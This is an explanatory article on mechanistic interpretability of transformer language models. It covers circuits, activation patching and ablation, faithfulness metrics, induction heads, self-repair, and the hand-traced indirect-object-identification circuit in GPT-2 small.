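# Circuits as explanations of transformer behaviour: how components combine, where they are reused, and how far they survive changes to the prompt

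## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside those layers, so nobody can look up why a model completed a sentence as it did. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by examining the model's internal computations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning compiled software back into readable source code.

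A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. The best-known example concerns indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Much of the evidence about circuits comes from short tasks like this one, with a clear right answer, and from models that are small by present standards, such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 with roughly 117 million parameters.

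Researchers disagree about how far a circuit survives a reworded prompt. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part comes from differences in how they build, test and compare circuits.

### The model as a sum of parts

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

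Attention heads and MLP layers add information to the vector at each position. An attention head computes a weight for each position up to the current one and copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the current one. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions. An MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

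Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at a given position after layer *l* is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and f(l) the output of its MLP layer. Nothing in this formula overwrites anything. The vector that comes out at the top is the original token vector plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and a last matrix converts it into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

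Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term among many, whatever the layers between have added. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. Each node is an attention head or an MLP layer, and each edge is a path from one component's output to a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is so large because every component has an edge to every later one, and because each head has three separate inputs: its query and key, which determine where it attends, and its value, which determines what it copies.

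A circuit keeps only a small part of this graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) applied an automatic search to GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to supply a later year. The search kept 68 edges. Other researchers divide the graph more finely, using single neurons as nodes or a separate node for each head at each token position, and a circuit at one level of detail does not translate directly into a circuit at another. Researchers also disagree on whether a circuit must be the smallest subgraph that performs the task. Hanna and colleagues require this in their definition, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that researchers typically do not claim it for the circuits they report.

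### Patching

To learn whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers change what it outputs and see what happens to the prediction. Patching does this by replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt. On the IOI task it takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run. The researcher feeds in the sentence about Mary and John and stores the output of every component.
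2. The corrupted run. The researcher feeds in an altered sentence that lacks the information needed for the answer, and stores those outputs too. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
3. The patched run. The researcher runs one of the two sentences again but overwrites the output of one chosen component with the value stored from the other sentence. All later components recompute as usual, and the researcher measures how far the prediction has moved.

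A full study repeats the patched run for each component of interest, and over many pairs of sentences.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts reveals the components that process which politician is named. It does not reveal components that register a political leader or favour the name of a country as the answer, even if they are necessary, because they behave the same way on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts in the experiment. A separate experiment is needed to test whether the result holds when a prompt is reworded.

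The direction of the patch also matters. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two can give quite different results. Suppose component C produces the right output only when it gets the right input from both A and B. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the researcher finds both. Denoising only one of them does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted, so the researcher finds only C. If C needs just one of the two inputs, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising misses both because C can still use the input that was left intact.

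Real models contain arrangements of both sorts. A head that works on the output of an earlier head resembles the case where both are needed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an example of the case where either will do. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, backup heads copy the correct name into the prediction only after an experimenter has disabled the heads that normally do so. Noising one component at a time therefore tends to understate how much the normal heads contribute.

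A researcher can also patch a single edge. Overwriting a node's output changes what every later component receives, whereas overwriting an edge changes only what one later component receives from that node. Patching edges lets a researcher tell whether component A acts on component C directly or only through component B.

### Ablation

Ablating a component or edge means replacing its specific contribution with something else. Circuit studies mostly use one of three replacements.

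Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, but later components may depend on its usual average output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes an average over many prompts. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template (a sentence frame into which names and other words are inserted), which preserved the grammar but removed the clue to the answer. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on a corrupted prompt, so it amounts to patching in the noising direction.

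The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a hand-written program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head carries only one thing the program uses, the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation takes the edge's value from another prompt, where the positions are the same, so the circuit can omit the edge. By the same reasoning, an IOI circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation can leave that out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the prompts alone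 do not define the task, so researchers must also state the ablation. Two papers that use different ablations may therefore report different circuits for the same prompts and both be correct.

### Logit difference and KL divergence

Patching and ablation both require a measure of how well the model still performs the task. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the main wrong answer. In the IOI example, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

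If only the two candidate names are considered, a logit difference of *d* gives the correct name a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). At a difference of 0 the two names are equally likely, and at 2 the correct name has a probability of about 88%. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences, which corresponds to about 97%. The mean probability of the correct name among all possible next tokens was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference excludes these words so that it measures only the choice between the names, not whether a name comes next.

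The logit difference also suits the way the model sums its components' outputs. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference adds roughly 2 whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Moving the difference from 0 to 2 raises the right name's probability against its rival by 38 percentage points, while moving it from 4 to 6 raises it by less than two. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that damages the corrupted run indiscriminately can look like a partial repair.

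Some studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from the full model's. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The KL divergence reflects changes that don't affect the logit difference, including many unrelated to the task.

### Faithfulness

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the test is to disable everything else at once. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's behaviour. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the model runs on the clean prompt, and each component *v* receives

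the sum, over all edges from *u* to *v*, of i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u)

where *i* is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, z(u) is the output of *u* in the current run, and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

The simplest score divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues' hand-traced circuit reached 87% in this way. The plain ratio has an awkward property, though: if the corrupted prompt still favours the right answer a little, a circuit with no edges in it scores above zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore subtract the corrupted baseline from both parts of the fraction:

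faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted baseline) / (full model − corrupted baseline)

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on the clean prompts and 1.0 on the corrupted ones.

| Circuit | Its logit difference | Plain ratio | Baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Small circuit | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Whole model | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
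| Circuit that overshoots | 5.2 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

The scale shifts again if the corrupted prompt reverses the answer, giving a baseline of −4.0. A circuit with no preference between the two names then scores 0 as a plain ratio but 0.50 with the baseline subtracted. Faithfulness figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula and corrupted prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as a distance, so lower is better.

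The overshooting circuit in the last row looks better at the task than the model does, which makes it a poor account of the model. It leaves out something that holds the full network's logit difference down to 4.0. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name, and a search that collects only helpful heads will miss them. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which a circuit for sentences with a temporary grammatical ambiguity had a faithfulness of 3.48.

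A circuit can also score well despite such omissions. One with half of the helpful heads and none of the opposing ones might score close to 1 by accident. This is one reason Wang and colleagues also asked whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it contained all the nodes the model uses for the task.

Some researchers do not treat overshooting as an error. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, note that researchers use the same word for two aims, finding the parts that help performance and finding every part with a marked effect, good or bad. They measure each aim separately. The second aim is the relevant one for explaining what the model is doing, and under it a score of 1.3 is as far from the target of 1 as a score of 0.7.

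The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5. Adding up the differences before dividing gives 4.1 over 4.1, a perfect 1. Taking the ratio for each prompt gives 0.9 and 5.0, with an average of 2.95. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes high unfaithfulness on prompts with a small denominator to the metric rather than to a serious defect of the circuit, and *Query Circuits* (2025) found the normalised score unreliable on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. These findings favour adding up first, but that can also hide real failures. When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit prompt by prompt, they found that it matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A reported average of 0.9 could therefore come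 from a circuit that works on nearly every prompt or from one whose errors cancel.

### Same parts, same work

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges or nodes they share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 67 contain 133 distinct edges in total, so their index is 67/133, or about 0.50. An index that looks low can still reflect substantial agreement, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would share fewer than one edge on average. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. For example, a circuit of 50 edges that lies wholly inside one of 200 scores 0.25.

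The measured overlap between circuits also depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, and pairs with no special relation had a Jaccard index of around 0.25 for nodes and often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. Many circuits use the same heads but connect them differently, so a claim that two circuits overlap means little without knowing whether it refers to nodes or edges.

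The index cannot measure whether the circuits perform the same function. That requires a transfer test, which runs a circuit found on one set of inputs on a different set to see whether it still works. Hanna and colleagues ran this test on two tasks, naming the country of a given capital and naming the category of a given thing (a diamond is a gem, for example). The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, but one transferred much better than the other. The category circuit, which was much larger, reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories.

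A transfer test can be strict or lenient, depending on which edges it preserves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level testing, which preserves only the edges that the search selected, from source-level testing, which preserves every outgoing edge of any node where a selected edge begins. Source-level testing therefore keeps connections that were never in the circuit, and the circuit may pass because of them.

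Two circuits can be compared by structure or by function, and the result of one comparison does not determine the result of the other. Structural sameness means having the same parts, and the Jaccard index measures it. Functional sameness means doing the same work, and testing it requires a transfer test or some other intervention on the model. Two circuits can share most of their heads and still fail on each other's inputs if the few edges that differ are the ones that matter. They can also share few edges and do the same job, because a model with backup heads and parallel routes contains more than one adequate subgraph that a search could find.

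## Why explanations moved from single neurons to circuits

The single neuron is the most obvious part of a neural network to study. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. Researchers can collect the inputs that give a neuron a high value and look for what they have in common.

In image models, explaining a single neuron often works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In one of its early layers they found a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When they generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one of the neurons, that neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the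 next orientation became more active. They also set the weights of a substitute by hand, based on their account of how the neurons work, and it behaved much like the originals. They could not rule out that something else occasionally activates these neurons, but "curve at this angle" is a good description of what each one detects.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that activate it most show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not some property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five unrelated things feeds into another that does the same, the single weight between them represents 25 different relationships.

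Olah and colleagues traced one way this mixing arises. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more things than it has neurons. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. But it means that the useful unit to describe in that layer is a weighted combination of neurons, which researchers call a direction, rather than a single neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, whether that involves one neuron or many.

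Language models were even harder to interpret. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had little success with the neurons in MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out and studied small attention-only transformers.

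### From labels to connections

Even if every neuron in a network responded to one clear feature, a list of labels would not explain how the network detects those features. InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues followed the weights and found that, over several layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to either. A network could also detect heads facing either way with a simpler design that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The label "dog head, any direction" fits both designs, so researchers have to examine the connections to find out which one the network uses.

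The connections between neurons also help to check the labels given to them. Three of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues give that certain neurons detect curves concern these connections: earlier neurons feed the detectors in the pattern a curve requires, later neurons use the detectors to build circles and spirals, and a copy with weights set by hand also detects curves. For these reasons they proposed studying circuits, meaning sets of features and the weights between them, in their own right. An explanation of a circuit can be proved wrong, because it implies what should happen when someone edits the weights. Olah and colleagues also conjectured that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, but called their evidence for this anecdotal.

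The meaning of "circuit" has since widened. Rai and colleagues describe how researchers who moved to transformers began to use whole components, such as attention heads, instead of features as the nodes of a circuit. Attention heads were easier to understand than MLP neurons, and their structure shows exactly how one head can depend on another.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head performs two operations that can be written down separately. Let x(j) be the residual stream vector at position j. To decide how much position i attends to position j, the head multiplies x(i) by a matrix W_Q to get a query and x(j) by a matrix W_K to get a key, and takes the dot product of the two:

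score(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j))

A softmax over the positions up to i turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each x(j) by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

The head's query-key part, W_Q and W_K, determines only where it attends, while its output-value part, W_V and W_O, determines only what it copies from there and in what form. To separate the two, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record the attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run of an attention-only model, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, setting aside the rescaling steps.

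In a transformer with a single layer of attention heads, each head can be explained by itself, because it reads the unmodified token vectors and its output goes straight to the logits. Its effect can be written as a table of three-token patterns, which lists how much an earlier token and the current one together raise or lower the score of each possible next token. By the measure Elhage and colleagues used, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model they examined mainly copy, which means they raise the score of whatever token they attend to.

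The tables can also be used to predict a kind of mistake. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its query-key part links "keep" to the current word, "in" or "at". Its output-value part links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but has no access to the current word. The head must therefore also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this sort in the weights, and a single head is enough to explain them.

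### Three ways heads combine

That stops being true with a second layer. The vector at position j is now a sum, e(j) + r(j), where e(j) is the original token vector and r(j) is what a first-layer head has added. Substituting this into the score of a second-layer head gives four terms:

score(i, j) = (W_Q e(i)) · (W_K e(j)) + (W_Q e(i)) · (W_K r(j)) + (W_Q r(i)) · (W_K e(j)) + (W_Q r(i)) · (W_K r(j))

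Only the first term depends on the second-layer head alone. In the second term, the earlier head supplies part of the key, and Elhage and colleagues call this key composition (K-composition). In the third, it supplies part of the query, and this is query composition (Q-composition). The fourth involves both. Someone who examines only the second-layer head sees one of the four terms and may get the attention pattern entirely wrong.

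Value composition (V-composition) changes what the second-layer head copies without changing its attention pattern. The head copies W_O W_V (e(j) + r(j)), so it passes on information that the first head has already moved. Together, the two heads act as a "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of their two patterns. For example, a head that finds the previous clause and another that finds the subject of a clause could together retrieve the subject of the previous clause. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could combine.

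Most of these pairs may never interact. Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads that use different parts have no effect on each other. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For key composition the measure is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK is the query-key matrix of the later head, W_OV is the output-value matrix of the earlier one, and ‖ ‖ is a measure of a matrix's overall size. In a two-layer model they at first found just one important kind of interaction, in which several second-layer heads took their keys from a single first-layer head. They later discovered a bug in the software behind this diagram. The corrected version shows more composition, including a second first-layer head that two of the later heads rely on,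 but the original link remains as important as before. A separate ablation test suggested that value composition contributed little in this model.

The structural argument shows only that the architecture allows heads to depend on one another in three ways. A researcher still has to measure which of them a given model uses.

### The induction mechanism, token by token

The link that Elhage and colleagues found forms an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence "A B C A", where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, the head attends to B at the second A, and B should come next if the pattern repeats.

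In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and adds a record of the earlier token to the residual stream. In the second layer, the induction head at the last position forms a query from the token there, A. It compares this query with keys it computes from the records, not from the tokens at those positions.

| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head | Does the record match the query "A"? |
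|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

Position 2 matches, so the induction head attends there. Its output-value part then copies the token at that position, B, and raises B's score as the next token. This works because the key at position 2 encodes the token before it, while the value encodes B itself.

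The second head depends on the first head's records. If, to use invented numbers, a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives position 2 about 98% of the attention. Without these records, all four scores are 0, so each position gets 25% and the second head copies a useless mixture. The previous-token head can't do the job alone either, because at the last position it attends to C, and its output there doesn't indicate that B once followed A.

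If a single head used ordinary keys, its query for A would match position 1, where the token is A, and the head would copy A instead of B. It could also use a fixed association from training, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but that fails for tokens the model has never seen together. The two-head mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

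The example also shows that a correct description of one component can leave out its role in the circuit. The first head does attend to the previous token, but that description omits how the head helps a later one find repeated text. Elhage and colleagues describe their induction heads as "totally reliant" on the first head.

A different combination of heads can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a model that adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. On "A B C A", an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position, 1, to the end of the sequence. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 2, where B is. In this mechanism, the earlier head supplies the induction head's query instead of its key. A researcher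 who knew only that a model contains an induction head therefore could not tell which connections to expect.

### Early evidence that induction heads matter

The main case for the importance of induction heads dates from 2022, when Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from tiny ones to a model with 13 billion parameters. They asked how far induction heads account for in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near its beginning. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

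In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form them in the usual way, never showed the jump. This suggests that induction heads caused the jump, but the timing could have another cause. Perhaps the model becomes able to combine heads in general at this point, and induction is only the most visible result.

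To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

Training sets the number s, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The blend directly gives a head information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change. The change is a good test of the structural argument because it removes the need for the second head and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

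The strongest evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning came from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In small models with MLP layers, they considered the same test only suggestive of a main role. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the claim rested on correlation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they did find individual examples of heads that fit the definition on random tokens and also did something more abstract, such as attending to the matching word in a translated sentence.

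### When other components make up for a missing one

Removing heads one at a time can understate their importance, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit show. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it recomputes. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information they might need.

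Later layers can change their behaviour when an earlier layer is ablated. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some MLP layers also compensated by suppressing the answer less than they had in the intact model. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

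Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so it was possible that single heads would behave more simply. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it cuts that contribution to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many such heads, especially in later layers, but the compensation was partial on average and very uneven. For the same head, it could range from almost none on one token to enough on another that the prediction improved after the ablation.

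Some of it has nothing to do with substitute heads. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a factor S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later attention or MLP layer to respond to the ablation, the result is

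change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, the original logit is 15 (an invented figure) and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair overall. Its size also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, on the tokens where the head contributed most, resample ablation amplified the remaining signal on about 91% of tokens, and zero ablation amplified it on all of them.

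Self-repair also complicates the search for circuits, because most search methods rely on ablation. If either of two parallel edges is enough for the task, a search that removes edges one by one can drop the first one it tests without loss, but then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore determines which edge stays in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues use this kind of redundancy to explain why small differences in the input can lead a search to different edges.

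### Circuits made of learned features

A circuit of whole heads and MLP layers may also show that an MLP layer matters without showing which of the layer's many computations is relevant. Studying polysemantic neurons doesn't resolve this, so researchers have returned to the original idea of a circuit of features, with a new way of finding the features.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Samuel Marks and colleagues used these features as nodes in their 2024 paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a behaviour, kept the important ones and added nodes for what the autoencoder missed. On tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, they needed far fewer features than neurons to account for a similar share of the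 model's performance. They also found a circuit in a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, and switched off the features related to gender, which made the classifier rely less on gender.

In 2025, Anthropic applied a related method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces attribution graphs, each describing the model's computation on one prompt. The nodes are features that stand in for the MLP layers, and the edges show how strongly one active feature drives another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to activate features that favour the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with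 ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt, though the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The original graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, so they can show that a head carried information from one position to another, but not why it attended there. On "A B C A", such a graph could show B reaching the last position but would omit the match that made the head attend to B, which takes two heads to compute.

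Whether a model appears to treat two inputs alike can also depend on whether the circuits being compared are made of features or components. The model might use the same head for two prompts but different features inside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compared circuits of components in 2026, say they did not test this possibility.

The smaller units are still useful. In a note added in 2023 to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Chris Olah cites work that found typical neurons in language models to be polysemantic, but he also mentions an interpretable neuron for the word "an", identified by Miller and Neo. One can name and test the role of the Texas features in the Dallas example without referring to the rest of the graph, and the same is true of a head that copies whatever it attends to. Such descriptions can be correct and useful by themselves, and they make a circuit easier to understand.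 They are incomplete when a component's effect depends on what another component has written, as with the keys of an induction head.

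## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, traced by hand

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI trained on ordinary web text, completes the sentence about Mary and John. They started at the output and worked backwards, one group of attention heads at a time. The result is the standard case study of a circuit, and it involves a longer chain of heads than the induction mechanism. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, gives the number of heads as 28 in the abstract but lists 26 in the full text.

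### The sentences

Every test sentence introduces two people and then names one of them again, as the person who gives or says something to the other. The correct next word is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and used each in two name orders. In the BABA order, the repeated name comes first in the pair ("John and Mary ... John"). In the ABBA order, it comes second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). They filled the templates from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words, all one token long so that positions line up across sentences. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

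The corrupted prompts are the three-name sentences also used to compute the averages for mean ablation, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice, which is much of the information the task requires.

### Path patching

To trace the connections between heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a form of edge patching. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting both from 0) affects the query of head 9.9:

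1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with head 8.6 set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its original value. Store the query that head 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the query of head 9.9 with the stored one, and let everything after it recompute. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

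Holding the other heads fixed in the second run blocks every route from 8.6 to 9.9 that passes through another head, but leaves routes through MLP layers open. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output, so a researcher can test a whole circuit as one hypothesis.

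### From the prediction back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits at the last token, "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These are the mover heads, which copy the token they attend to into the prediction. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's output-value matrices and converted the results into logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

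A head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the choice between the names must come from the attention pattern. The keys are an unlikely source, because the model computes the key for "Mary" from the words up to "Mary", before either name has repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the movers' queries, and found four, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which are called the inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The inhibition heads attend from the word "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output reduces the movers' attention to that name.

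Their output could identify what to avoid in two ways. A token signal would carry the name "John" itself, and a position signal would carry the place where "John" first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the names in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went ...") reverses the position signal but keeps the repeated name. Replacing both names with random ones throughout keeps the positions but makes the token signal irrelevant. They measured these logit differences:

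| Token signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the six values fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

Here *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. With only the position reversed, the model gives "John" the higher logit, even though the inhibition heads still carry the correct name to avoid. The position signal seems to encode the distance from the second "John" back to the first. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a longer beginning but the same distance between the two, the logit difference barely changed. They say their evidence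 on exactly what the signals contain is incomplete.

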